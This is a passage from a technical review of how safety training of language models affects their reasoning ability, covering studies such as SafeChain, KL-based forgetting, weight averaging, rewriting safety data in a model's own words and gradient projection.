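The answers without reasoning support the view that the damage comes from teaching a model not to think. They cost more than 20 points on LiveCodeBench in both models, while SafeChain cost nothing there. Refusals alone can't explain this, since both sets contain the same requests and more than half of them are harmless. (GPT-3.5 is also a weaker model than the one that wrote SafeChain, so the quality of the answers may have played a part.)

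SafeChain's apparent gain on AIME24, from 5 correct answers out of 30 to 13 in the 8-billion-parameter model, probably isn't real. Zhang and colleagues tested the same starting model four times and got an average of 39.2 percent, so the 16.7 percent starting score in the table looks unusually low.

The two studies differed in more than model size. Huang and colleagues trained only on harmful requests from SafeChain, made five passes through them instead of two, and set the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the model's weights, five times higher. Jiang and colleagues also trained only DeepSeek models, which are suited to learning from text that another DeepSeek model wrote.

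No experiment has varied all of these factors together, but there is some evidence on each. Zhang and colleagues found that harmless examples greatly reduced over-refusal but made little difference to reasoning scores. The learning rate mattered more. The best rate for their 7-billion-parameter model was a tenth of the one Huang and colleagues used, and higher rates clearly reduced its reasoning scores and also made it less safe. The match between writer and model probably matters too, since the DeepSeek model in Huang and colleagues' experiment answered only two fewer GPQA questions correctly after training, despite the high learning rate and the lack of harmless examples.

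In both studies, SafeChain improved safety much less than the alternatives without real reasoning did. Models trained on it lost little reasoning ability but became only modestly safer. It took further work to find out whether a model could become much safer and still keep its reasoning ability.

### Safer models that kept their reasoning

Zhang and colleagues tested this on four reasoning models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They trained each one on 1,000 refusals and 100 harmless examples, and varied the thinking that came before the refusal. In one version GPT-4o, a chat model, wrote a short thought about whether the request was harmful. In another the chain of thought was empty. The table gives average accuracy on MATH-500, AIME24 and LiveCodeBench, followed by the share of harmful requests that succeeded, averaged over plain requests and two kinds of attack:

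| Model | Before | Short thought | Empty thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 58.4 / 63.3 | 59.7 / 7.3 | 58.4 / 63.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 47.2 / 60.0 | 42.8 / 6.0 | 44.3 / 34.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 80.0 / 60.0 | 77.0 / 12.7 | 66.8 / 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 73.5 / 52.0 | 75.3 / 1.3 | 54.4 / 26.7 |

With a short thought, the largest model became almost immune to these attacks and lost no accuracy. The share of harmful requests that succeeded fell by 51 points, which makes this the strongest evidence against an unavoidable trade-off. Huang and colleagues' model achieved a fall of 60 points on their own test but lost half of its accuracy. The largest model's result also shows that the thought can be short, as long as it considers the request.

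The Llama and Qwen3 models lost 3 to 4 points. Zhang and colleagues consider reasoning "largely unaffected", which is fair for most of their results, but the Llama model scored lower after all six kinds of safety training they tried. That suggests a small real loss but isn't conclusive, because all six comparisons use the same starting score. If that score was high by chance, all six would look like losses.

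Empty thoughts lowered each model's scores mainly in one subject. The 32-billion-parameter model fell from 92.2 to 52.2 percent on MATH-500 but kept its score in programming. Qwen3-14B fell from 63.9 to 25.9 percent in programming but kept nearly all of its mathematics score. A general loss of reasoning ability would probably have shown up in both subjects, so it seems more likely that each model learned to skip thinking on some kinds of prompt and continued as before on the rest.

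Other studies also find that the result depends on the data. *Beyond SFT* (2025) reports that SafeChain-style data noticeably lowered AIME scores, while another safety dataset, STAR-1, barely changed reasoning ability. The SafeChain loss has therefore been reproduced outside Huang and colleagues' laboratory, though not in every model. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* reproduces the much larger loss from short refusals and offers a way to reduce it. *ThinkSafe* (2026), which has the model write its own refusals, and *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), which uses verifiable rewards, also aim to make reasoning models safer with little or no loss of ability.

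### Reinforcement learning and commercial models

All of the losses above come from SFT. Latif and colleagues made one of the few measurements of safety training by reinforcement learning. They trained VibeThinker-3B, a small model that is very strong at mathematics, with the group-based algorithm also used for Olmo 3, a language model as the judge, and a KL penalty. After training, the model solved 176 of 200 mathematics problems, down from 186, and its rate of unsafe responses barely changed, from 15.4 to 15.2 percent.

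A second method did better. It makes random changes to the weights, moves the model towards the changes that score well, and pulls the weights back towards their starting values. The resulting model solved one fewer problem than before, and its unsafe responses fell to 9.9 percent. This isn't a fair comparison of the two algorithms, because they used different training prompts and each was run only once, but it shows that a reasoning model can lose accuracy under reinforcement learning without becoming safer.

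By contrast, mathematics and safety scores both rose in the extended training run that produced Olmo 3.1 Think. That run is closer to how a company would build a model, since it didn't add a separate stage of refusal training at the end. The safety gain may still have limited the improvement in mathematics, but nobody trained a matching version without it for comparison.

A helpful-only version of a commercial model would provide the missing comparison, and at least one laboratory makes such versions. In a July 2026 report on Claude Opus 5, Anthropic used one to test whether the model could run an online influence campaign by itself. The helpful-only version fell well short, and the fully trained model refused to take part. The test measured what the model could do for a malicious user, and because the fully trained model refused, the results don't show whether it had lost reasoning ability.

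Anthropic's May 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.8 gives cybersecurity results with and without safeguards. The model was somewhat more capable than its predecessor on most of the tests without safeguards, and about equal to it with them. Safeguards can lower scores by blocking answers the model is able to produce, so the gap between the two sets of results doesn't measure the safety tax on reasoning.

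A simple and useful experiment would be for the laboratory to give both versions the same harmless mathematics, science and programming problems, with thinking turned on, and publish each version's accuracy, refusals and length of thoughts.

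## Finding the cause of a capability loss

When a model scores lower after alignment training, the right repair depends on the cause. Adding harmless questions to the training data helps a model that refuses too much, for instance, but does nothing for one that learned from a faulty reward. Some low scores involve no lost ability at all, because the model refused or used a format that the scoring program rejected. The other losses have four main candidate causes:

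| Cause | What goes wrong | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| Forgetting | Changing the weights for one task disturbs others | Losses appear on tasks outside the training data and grow as the model moves away from its starting point |
| Unfamiliar text | The model imitates answers it would rarely have written | The loss shrinks when the model writes its own training answers |
| Flawed reward | Training favours something other than good answers | The reward keeps rising while independent tests get worse |
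| Real conflict | The change that makes the model safer also makes it less able | The loss remains with good data, an accurate reward and every method tried |

Several signs can appear together. Unfamiliar text often pulls a model a long way from its starting point, for example, and so causes forgetting.

### Forgetting and distance from the starting model

A neural network uses the same weights for everything it does, so training on one task can change its answers on another. Shenfeld and colleagues tested whether the damage depends on how much the weights change, using an image classifier small enough to train many times. They first trained it to recognise clothing and to tell even digits from odd ones, then trained it further on digits alone and measured how much accuracy it lost on clothing.

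The size of the weight changes explained only 34 to 58 percent of the variation in forgetting, depending on the measure of size. KL divergence from the starting model on the digit task explained 96 percent. In language models with 3 billion parameters, KL divergence explained 71 percent.

They also compared SFT with reinforcement learning on mathematics, science questions and tool use. For reinforcement learning, they used GRPO, which compares a group of answers to the same prompt, and left out the KL penalty. Models trained with GRPO learned the new tasks with almost no loss on six older benchmarks, while those trained with SFT improved on the new tasks only by losing accuracy on the old ones.

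A small example shows why reinforcement learning moves the model less than training on demonstrations does. Suppose a model answers a question with A 50 percent of the time, B 30 percent and C 20 percent, and both B and C are correct. Rewarding correct answers removes A and keeps the ratio of B to C, so the model ends at 60 percent B and 40 percent C. Its KL divergence from the starting model is log 2, or 0.69. Training on demonstrations that always give C would produce 100 percent C, a divergence of log 5, or 1.61. Both trained models are always right, but the second has moved more than twice as far. Shenfeld and colleagues proved that, under simplifying assumptions, reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the fully correct model closest to the starting one.

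Reinforcement learning limits forgetting only because it changes the model less. For the image classifier, Shenfeld and colleagues could calculate which correct labels required the smallest change to the model. SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did.

Reinforcement learning differs from SFT in two ways: the model learns from its own answers, and it learns from wrong answers as well as right ones. To find out which difference protects old abilities, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on the science questions. Reinforcement learning that ignored wrong answers preserved old abilities about as well as GRPO. SimPO, a preference method that learns from fixed pairs of right and wrong answers, behaved like SFT. The protection therefore came from training the model on its own answers, known as on-policy training.

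In *CapTrack*'s experiments, DPO lost far less capability than SFT, even though both learn from fixed pairs. DPO's reference model, which SimPO lacks, limits how far training moves the model and may explain the difference.

### Whose answers the model learns from

*Retaining by Doing* made a similar comparison on larger models. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrote the SFT answers, and the team kept only the correct ones. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B, in percentage points:

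| Training task | SFT: gain on task | SFT: average loss elsewhere | GRPO: gain on task | GRPO: average loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| General knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

Wrong answers in the training data can't explain these losses. The average includes two safety tests, so not all of the losses are losses of ability. The format of the model's answers probably contributes too. After SFT on arithmetic puzzles, the model's win rate on a chat benchmark fell from 41.6 percent to zero. A model that could still chat but had learned to answer everything like an arithmetic puzzle would get the same score.

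Models still forgot a lot when they learned from correct answers they had written themselves before training began. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way on general knowledge lost 34.6 points elsewhere, compared with 28.9 when it learned from the larger model's answers. Forgetting mostly disappeared when the model wrote new answers at the start of each pass through the data, probably because old answers stop representing the model once training has changed it. A developer who tests for unfamiliar text as the cause using a single batch of the model's own answers could therefore wrongly rule it out.

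*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) offers an explanation of how correct demonstrations can do harm. Training fits the style of an answer as well as its meaning, and fitting the style can shift the boundary between meanings. The proof shows that this can happen in a very simple classifier that outputs one token, but not how often it happens in a language model.

The size of each update matters as well as the text. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning*, kept the training data the same and changed how quickly the model could adopt it. For each token of a demonstration, they computed the ratio

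$$r_t = \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

where π_old is a recent copy of the model. Once the ratio passes 1.28, that token stops contributing to the update until the copy is refreshed. A token with a probability of 1 percent therefore needs about 16 refreshes to reach 50 percent. Tokens that already suit the model need little change, so the limit mostly slows the unfamiliar ones.

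They trained two assistants on long worked solutions to mathematics problems:

| Model | Test | Before | SFT | SFT with KL penalty | Proximal SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Mathematics | 20.1 | 36.8 | 34.5 | 35.9 |
| | Following instructions | 78.1 | 33.5 | 34.2 | 69.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Mathematics | 38.0 | 48.0 | 47.1 | 47.0 |
| | Following instructions | 73.9 | 54.4 | 55.4 | 73.0 |

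Proximal SFT improved mathematics nearly as much as ordinary SFT and avoided most of the damage to instruction-following, so learning these solutions didn't require that damage. When Zhu and colleagues started with ordinary SFT and then switched to proximal SFT, the Llama model scored only 33.1 on instruction-following. Ordinary SFT evidently did the damage early, and the later proximal training didn't repair it.

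The Llama model's general knowledge improved even under ordinary SFT, so the capability loss wasn't broad. The model may have learned to write long chains of thought that broke word limits or exceeded the 4,096 tokens allowed on the instruction test.

Zhu and colleagues also trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen base model on preferred answers, using either SFT or proximal SFT, and then applied DPO. The proximal version kept more of its general ability. Before DPO, the two versions scored about the same on a chat benchmark (12.2 for SFT and 11.8 for proximal SFT), but after DPO the SFT version scored 17.0 and the proximal version scored 23.3. A developer who tested only the finished models might blame DPO for a problem that began in SFT.

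### When distance is a poor guide

KL divergence doesn't always predict forgetting as well as it did for Shenfeld and colleagues. In *Retaining by Doing*, the correlation between the two was 0.52, and some models diverged more but forgot less. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found a moderate positive correlation on one dataset and often a negative one on another, though each correlation used only six results.

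One reason may be that these studies measured drift on the new task, while forgetting happens on old ones. In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that drift on the new task predicts forgetting well only when the old and new tasks are similar. They trained models that handle images and text on five tasks in turn, including navigation, medical questions and financial charts. All five datasets came out in 2025, so the models were less likely to have seen them in pretraining. Models trained with standard reinforcement learning forgot earlier tasks, and a KL penalty on the current task slowed learning without preventing the loss. This fits the InstructGPT result, where a much stronger KL penalty on customers' prompts didn't restore reading comprehension.

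Luo and colleagues proved a limit on how much performance can change on an old task:

$$\left|\text{change in average reward}\right| \le R\sqrt{\frac{H}{2}\,D}$$

Here R is the range of possible rewards, H is the maximum number of tokens in an answer, and D is the average KL divergence per token on the old task. Suppose the reward is 0 or 1, answers have at most 200 tokens, and D is 0.0001. Accuracy can then change by at most 10 points. For a reasoning model that writes up to 20,000 tokens, the same D gives a limit of 100 points, which is the most that accuracy could change anyway.

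The theory in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) helps explain why reinforcement learning causes forgetting in some experiments and not others. It predicts that SFT on new data alone eventually reduces the probability of the old behaviour to zero, while mixing in old data preserves that behaviour in proportion to the old data's share of the mix. It also predicts that reinforcement learning barely disturbs the old behaviour when the old and new behaviours are very different. But the theory assumes a training target that explicitly includes the old behaviour, and a real reward may not include it. In simulations, *Retaining by Doing* found that reinforcement learning begins to cause forgetting when the new target is far from anything the model already does.

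A model can lose abilities it gained earlier in the same on-policy run. When every attempt in a group succeeds, GRPO provides no training signal for that problem, so later updates can undo the model's ability to solve it. Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026) isolated this effect in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* by saving the successful answers from reinforcement learning runs and using them for SFT, once in their original order and once shuffled.

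As a 3-billion-parameter Llama model learned to program, researchers recorded its best success rate on each problem during training. With the training answers in their original order, the best rates averaged 41.8 points above the starting rates, but the model lost 12.4 of those points by the end, for a net gain of 29.4. With the same answers shuffled, the rise was 37.5 points and the loss 4.3, for a net gain of 33.2. Some of the measured loss may be noise, because the best of several measurements is often a lucky one. Still, testing only before and after training would show just the net gain, so a developer has to test intermediate versions to find this kind of forgetting.

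### A better preference score and a worse model

A flawed reward can damage a model even if the model changes only a little. The sign of this is that the training objective improves while scores on independent tests fall. In *The Viscosity of Logic*, Pollanen (2026) found an example with DPO after training three 7-billion-parameter base models at 13 values of β. For Llama 2, the correlation between how strongly a model favoured the preferred answers and its score on logic questions was −0.91. Choosing β by the preference score would have favoured the Llama 2 models that were worst at logic.

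A larger β normally keeps a DPO model closer to the reference model, though Pollanen describes it as more "alignment pressure". To predict a preference with 90 percent confidence, the model has to shift the log-probability gap between the two answers by 22 when β is 0.1 and by 220 when β is 0.01.

Mistral 7B's logical ability didn't change smoothly with β. Pollanen scored logic by how much more probability the model gave the right answer than the wrong one, so a positive score means it favored the right answer. The score was −0.23 at a β of 0.006, +0.16 at 0.008, −0.06 at 0.009 and +0.15 at 0.012, then fell to −0.44 at 0.05. Repeating a run with a different random seed could change the score's sign. Qwen 1.5's score changed much more smoothly under the same procedure.

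Pollanen also found that changing β to a better value might not reverse a loss. Across five seeds, Mistral averaged +0.29 on logic after 200 steps at a β of 0.01. After 200 steps at 0.02 followed by 200 at 0.01, it averaged −0.12. But the second group trained for twice as long, and without a group trained for 400 steps at 0.01, it is unclear whether the higher β or the extra training caused the loss.

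The logic score also comes from only three questions. Mistral's accuracy on school mathematics peaked at a β of 0.02, where its logic score was slightly negative, so the logic score may be a poor measure of general reasoning. The experiment gives good reason to try several values of β and several seeds, but it is only weak evidence that DPO permanently damages reasoning.

### Different methods, different internal changes

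Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, compared six preference methods on three assistants with 3 to 4 billion parameters. They trained a simple classifier to tell preferred answers from rejected ones using only the model's internal activations. Its accuracy shows how clearly the model represents the difference. The table gives the results for two of the assistants, with scores out of 10 on a chat benchmark:

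| Method | How it learns | Internal preference signal | Llama 3.2 3B (6.33 before) | Qwen3 4B (7.35 before) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Reinforcement learning, as in InstructGPT | About the same | 6.23 | 7.37 |
| GRPO | Compares answers within a group | Clearer | 6.36 | 7.35 |
| KTO | Single answers marked good or bad | Clearer | 6.31 | 7.28 |
| SimPO | Pairs, without a reference model | About the same | 6.62 | 7.33 |
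| DPO | Pairs, with a reference model | Less clear | 6.45 | 7.39 |
| ORPO | SFT plus a penalty on rejected answers | Less clear | 2.12 | 5.41 |

DPO and ORPO both made the preference signal less clear. DPO changed the direction of internal features, while ORPO weakened them, and only ORPO hurt the chat scores. A less clear preference signal therefore doesn't show that a model has lost ability, so inspecting a model's internals can't replace testing it.

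The choice of model mattered as much as the method. ORPO barely affected the third assistant, SmolLM3, whose score went from 4.84 to 4.70. Unsuitable training settings might explain the Llama model's collapse. With only 80 scored replies per model, differences of a tenth of a point could easily be chance. Sinha and colleagues didn't alter the features to see whether behaviour changed, so they can't tell whether weakened features caused ORPO's low scores.

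### Safety and ability as directions

If none of these explanations accounts for a loss, safety and the ability may really conflict. Young's theory, which gave the trade-off curve in the discussion of measurement, describes such a conflict inside a model. At each layer, a model represents its input as a list of numbers, whose length is the model's width. In the theory, safety and the ability each have a direction in the space of these lists. Alignment shifts the representation, and the gain in either one is the part of the shift that lies along its direction.

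The budget B, which limits the length of the shift, stands in for the KL penalty. For small shifts, KL divergence grows with the square of that length, and faster in some directions than others, but Young's main formula treats all directions alike.

Coordinates explain the numbers in the earlier example, which had a budget of 1 and an angle of 120 degrees. If safety's direction is (1, 0), the ability's direction is (−0.5, 0.87). The shift (1, 0) uses the whole budget on safety and lowers the ability by 0.5. The shift (0.87, 0.5) is at right angles to the ability's direction, so it raises safety by 0.87 and leaves the ability unchanged. Methods that project training updates away from capability directions aim for this kind of shift.

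Young also defines a tax rate, which is easy to misread. For a single ability it is the squared cosine of the angle:

$$\tau = \cos^2 \alpha$$

The rate is 0.25 at both 120 and 60 degrees, but at 60 degrees, using the whole budget for safety raises ability by 0.5. Squaring removes the sign, so the rate is the same for a loss and a gain of the same size. The rate does determine how much safety is available while ability stays fixed, B√(1 − τ), which is 0.87 at both angles.

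The rate is 1 at an angle of either 0 or 180 degrees. Young treats 0 degrees as the hardest case, although safety and ability rise together there and conflict completely at 180 degrees. The cosine itself is better for predicting a loss because it is negative when the two directions conflict.

The theory also predicts what happens as models get wider. If *d* is the width, the tax rate is approximately

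$$\tau \approx \tau_0 + \frac{m'}{d}$$

The first part, τ₀, comes from overlap between the tasks themselves. Young's example is persuasive writing, which may use the same understanding of a reader's beliefs as manipulation, so a wider model wouldn't separate them. The second part comes from *m′* abilities that are unrelated to safety but overlap with it because the model has to fit many features into limited space. If τ₀ is 0.15 and *m′* is 200, the rate falls from 0.25 at a width of 2,000 to 0.175 at 8,000. But if the number of such abilities grows in proportion to the width, the second part doesn't shrink as width increases.

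Young derived these predictions from assumptions and didn't measure them. The theory assumes that safety and abilities are straight directions, that the directions of unrelated abilities are random, and that alignment changes the model only slightly. Young suggests that reasoning shares internal machinery with safety, which would explain why refusal training damaged reasoning models, but a simpler explanation is that the refusals taught the models not to think.

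### An order for checking

Suppose a model loses 10 points in mathematics after safety training. It makes sense to begin with the cheapest checks:

1. **Refusals and format.** Read a sample of the failed answers, count the refusals, and score the rest again with a program that accepts any clear statement of the right answer. Try a few worked examples in the prompt as well. If the loss falls from 10 points to 2, the model still has most of its ability.
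2. **Drift from the reference.** Measure KL divergence on mathematics prompts as well as on the safety prompts, at several points in training. If accuracy falls as drift on the mathematics prompts grows, forgetting is likely, and a run with smaller updates can test this. If answers are short and there is almost no drift on those prompts, the model can't have lost much, so go back to the scoring.
3. **Data source.** Repeat the training with answers that the current model writes, and refresh them on each pass. Compare the two versions at the same level of safety, since a version that learned less about safety may also have lost less. If training used a reward or preference pairs, check whether people or independent tests agree that higher-scoring answers are better.
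4. **Model size.** Repeat the best version of the training on larger models from the same family, again at equal safety. A loss that shrinks with size is probably not a basic conflict. One that stays the same might be, but faulty data can also harm models of every size, which is why this check should come after the data has passed the third.

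## Reducing the loss within post-training

Developers can recover some of the ability lost to alignment without moving alignment to a different stage of training. The oldest remedy is replay, which mixes general examples into the alignment data, as OpenAI did when it continued to train InstructGPT on pretraining text. Developers can also average the model's weights from before and after training, rewrite the safety data in the model's own style, or remove the part of each update that harms an ability.

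Sun and colleagues tried several remedies on one model. They took the finished assistant version of Llama 3.1 8B and trained it on 10,000 safety examples, first with SFT and then with DPO. On the two safety tests, StrongReject and WildChat, a higher score is safer:

| Version | StrongReject | WildChat | Following instructions (IFEval) | Knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 56.6 | 15.8 | 67.3 | 71.1 |
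| Safety training alone | 99.9 | 59.4 | 43.3 | 69.0 |
| With replay | 75.7 | 17.6 | 59.2 | 66.7 |
| With averaged weights | 83.3 | 36.0 | 62.1 | 70.2 |
| With low-rank updates | 99.9 | 80.8 | 16.8 | 61.2 |
| With projected updates | 94.5 | 45.8 | 57.7 | 70.0 |

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the model's weights and trains small added matrices. It did the most damage of the remedies tested, although developers often expect it to limit forgetting. The others all recovered some instruction-following but lost some safety.

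### Replaying general data

Sun and colleagues tried replay by adding 10,000 general examples to the safety data. This recovered 16 of the 24 points lost on IFEval but erased nearly all of the gain on WildChat, probably because the mix contained too much general data. In an SFT run, the general examples raised the amount of training text from 4.0 to 25.2 million tokens, so about 84 percent of the text was unrelated to safety. Training time rose from 1 hour 49 minutes to 4 hours 5 minutes. A smaller share of general data would have diluted the safety data less and shortened training, but it would also have protected general capability less.

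Replay protects only what the sample covers. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) replayed up to four times as much pretraining text as they had alignment data. That was only about 0.01 percent of the pretraining corpus, and averaging weights worked better than replay on two of their three groups of tests. Few companies release their pretraining text, so developers who download a model usually have to substitute other data, which can change the model in new ways. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, the model had slightly less knowledge with replay than without it.

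### Averaging weights from before and after

Averaging needs no further training. If θ₀ is the list of a model's weights before alignment and θ₁ the list afterwards, the blended model has the weights

$$\theta_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_1$$

where α runs from 0 (the old model) to 1 (the aligned one). A weight that training moved from 0.40 to 0.50 becomes 0.42 when α is 0.2. The developer makes several blends, tests each one and keeps the best. This works only because the two models are close relatives. Averaging the weights of two unrelated models would normally produce nonsense.

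Lin and colleagues did the early work on this. They fine-tuned OpenLLaMA-3B, a small open model, on conversations, then aligned it by repeatedly sampling several answers to each prompt and training on the one that a reward model scored highest. As the reward rose, translation and reading comprehension got steadily worse, while common-sense reasoning improved at first and then declined.

"Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF" plots reward against ability for several methods of reducing the ability a model loses during RLHF. These include stopping early, penalising changes to the weights, low-rank updates, penalising departures from the pre-RLHF model's outputs, and averaging the weights from before and after RLHF. Every method reduced the loss of ability but also reduced the reward. At a given reward, averaging kept more ability than nearly all the others.

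They then divided the model's 26 layers into three blocks and gave each block its own α. Blending only the layers nearest the input improved both reward and ability. Their explanation is that early layers do work that all tasks share, such as representing words, and that two models relying on partly different features are less likely to fail together. Their supporting proof is for a simple classifier.

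Lin and colleagues recommended an average α of 0.2 for the layered version, which by their formula moves the weights only a fifth of the way towards the aligned model. On Zephyr-7B, a chat model trained with DPO, the layered version raised the win rate on a chat benchmark from 8.1 to 9.3 percent, the reading comprehension score from 37.5 to 38.9 and the translation score from 36.6 to 37.2. Gains this small could partly be due to chance. Lin and colleagues also said that the tax "has not been fully eliminated".

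Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, blended newer models and found something better than a compromise. They combined a base model with the finished assistant made from it, so α covers all of post-training and not only the preference stage. These are results for Gemma 3 12B. The calibration error is the one defined earlier, where lower is better, and ToxiGen is a safety test on toxic language, where higher is better:

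| α | Knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | Calibration error | IFEval | Hard mathematics | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 42.4 | 0.02 | 19.4 | 16.3 | 43.2 |
| 0.4 | 44.3 | 0.22 | 40.7 | 38.8 | 43.3 |
| 0.8 | 42.1 | 0.40 | 67.1 | 52.9 | 58.1 |
| 0.9 | 41.4 | 0.43 | 76.2 | 55.1 | 58.2 |
| 1 (assistant) | 39.8 | 0.53 | 77.1 | 55.8 | 86.4 |

At an α of 0.4, the blend scored higher on MMLU-Pro than either parent and had less than half the assistant's calibration error. Picking the best of nine blends on the same test exaggerates the gain a little. But every blend from 0.1 to 0.7 beat both parents, and Hu and colleagues found similar gains in Qwen models, so the gain wasn't luck. Temperature scaling would have improved only the calibration. Blending also improved predictions of how groups of people would answer survey questions. The best blend scored 20.4, compared with 7.7 for the base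 model and 18.2 for the assistant.

However, the same blend lost 36 points on following instructions and 17 in mathematics, and was no better than the base model on ToxiGen. A setting of 0.9, only slightly closer to the base model than the full assistant, kept nearly all the assistant's skills but lost about two thirds of the ToxiGen gain. So the "sweet spot" that Hu and colleagues describe exists for knowledge and calibration, but someone who needs a safe assistant probably can't use it.

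Hu and colleagues reply that blends create no new danger, because anyone can already download the base model. That is a reasonable argument about public access, but it doesn't help a company whose customers expect its assistant to behave safely. They also say that no blend is less safe than the base model, but the Qwen 2.5 7B blends scored between 57.8 and 59.3 on ToxiGen, below the base model's 60.3, though the difference may be noise.

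Sun and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Averaging recovered more instruction-following than any other remedy they tried, but it lost 17 points of the gain on StrongReject. It weakens all the changes made by training, including the wanted ones, so it suits cases where training went further than needed.

### Putting safety data in the model's own words

Models tend to forget more when they learn from text they would rarely have written. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, from February 2026, applies this to safety data. The procedure is short:

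1. Take an existing set of harmful requests, each with a chain of thought and a refusal.
2. Ask the model that needs the training to put the chain of thought in its own words, and then do the same for the answer.
3. Discard rewrites that run past 5,000 tokens or comment on the task instead of doing it, and use the original text in their place.
4. Train on the result with ordinary SFT.

The team tested this on s1.1-7B, a smaller model related to the one in *Safety Tax*, with three sets of about 1,000 examples. Before training, the model averaged 57.8 percent on four reasoning tests and gave safe answers to 38.3 percent of harmful requests.

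| Safety data | Reasoning, original text | Reasoning, rewritten | Safe answers, original text | Safe answers, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short refusals from *Safety Tax* | 18.5 | 48.7 | 99.5 | 96.3 |
| R1-ACT | 21.1 | 42.3 | 98.4 | 98.4 |
| STAR-1 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 98.4 | 98.1 |

Rewriting the short refusals cut the capability loss they caused from 39 points to 9 and lowered safety by 3 points. In the 32-billion-parameter version, the reasoning score fell from 68.4 to 47.0 after training on the original refusals and to 60.1 after training on the rewritten ones. Safety was 97.0 percent with the original refusals and 93.9 percent with the rewritten ones, and most of that difference came from one test of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

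These improvements are large, but matching the model's style may not have caused them. The short refusals and R1-ACT both use fixed patterns of thought. Asking a reasoning model to rewrite them probably also produces longer and more varied thinking, which could protect reasoning by itself. STAR-1 already contained real deliberation, and rewriting it helped by only 3.4 points. If style were the main problem, rewriting STAR-1 should have helped more, since another model wrote its text too.

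The team's evidence that loss tracks the mismatch has a related weakness. They measured mismatch by comparing the trained model's answers to mathematics problems with the original model's answers. A model that has stopped reasoning will write very different answers and get more of them wrong, so mismatch and loss would rise together whatever the cause. A better test would be to rewrite the refusals in another model's style, keeping the length and amount of deliberation the same.

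One run, which trained the 7-billion-parameter model on rewritten short refusals with low-rank updates, showed no measurable loss. The model's reasoning score rose from 57.8 to 59.2 percent and its safety score from 38.3 to 98.7 percent. The matching run on the original refusals isn't a useful comparison, because it left the safety scores unchanged and evidently taught the model almost nothing.

Rewriting takes little compute, since the model only has to produce about a thousand short texts, but a developer has to repeat it for every model. It also doesn't change which requests are used in training, so it can't be expected to fix over-refusal. The original model answered every harmless request on XSTest, a set of safe questions that sound dangerous. After training on the short refusals, it answered only about half of them. R1-ACT did better, at 81 percent, because its examples teach the model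 to judge whether a request is harmful before deciding whether to answer.

### Removing the harmful part of each update

Projection changes the updates and can leave the data as it is. Write *g_r* for the gradient of the loss on reasoning problems, the direction in weight space in which that loss rises fastest, and *g_s* for the gradient of the safety loss. Training moves the weights by −η*d*, where *d* is the chosen direction and η is a small step size. To first order, the reasoning loss then changes by

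$$-\eta\,\langle g_r, d\rangle$$

where the angle brackets stand for the dot product. Ordinary safety training sets *d* equal to *g_s*. If the dot product of the two gradients is positive, the step improves reasoning as well. If it's negative, the step makes reasoning worse.

The aim is therefore to find the direction closest to *g_s* that doesn't increase the reasoning loss:

$$\min_d \;\|d - g_s\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \langle d, g_r\rangle \ge 0$$

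When the gradients don't conflict, the answer is *g_s* itself. When they do, the best *d* lies on the boundary, where its dot product with *g_r* is zero. Setting the derivative of the Lagrangian to zero shows that *d* must equal *g_s* plus some multiple *c* of *g_r*. Taking the dot product with *g_r* gives

$$\langle g_s, g_r\rangle + c\,\|g_r\|^2 = 0$$

and solving for *c* gives the rule

$$d = g_s - \frac{\min\left(0,\langle g_s, g_r\rangle\right)}{\|g_r\|^2}\; g_r$$

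Suppose the reasoning gradient *g_r* is (1, 0) and the safety gradient is (−0.6, 0.8). Their dot product is −0.6 and *g_r* has length 1, so the rule adds 0.6 × (1, 0) to the safety gradient, which becomes (0, 0.8). With a step size of 0.1, the original update would have raised the reasoning loss by about 0.06, and the projected one leaves it unchanged. However, the projected update lowers the safety loss by only 0.064 per step instead of 0.1.

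The calculation ignores the curvature of the loss, which means that even a step at right angles to *g_r* can raise the reasoning loss by an amount that grows with the square of the step size. Taking twice as many steps of half the size covers the same distance and halves the bound on the total increase, so smaller steps strengthen the guarantee but don't make it exact.

*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses this one-sided rule. (This is a different team from the Sun and colleagues who compared the remedies above.) The method first fine-tunes a reasoning model on 100 safety examples, then applies reinforcement learning to safety and reasoning problems together, with a language model grading the safety answers. It projects each safety gradient before adding the reasoning gradient.

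Sun and colleagues' orthogonal gradient projection, from February 2026, works with SFT and DPO. It computes a gradient for each ability it aims to protect, using up to 200 examples for each, and removes any part of the safety gradient that lies along one of them, whether that part would help or harm the ability. SAVeR² would leave a safety gradient of (0.6, 0.8) unchanged, but orthogonal projection would reduce it to (0, 0.8), discarding a change that would have improved reasoning. The ability gradients go out of date as the model changes, so the method recomputes them every 5 steps in DPO and every 30 in SFT. An SFT run took 2 hours 56 minutes, longer than plain SFT but shorter than replay.

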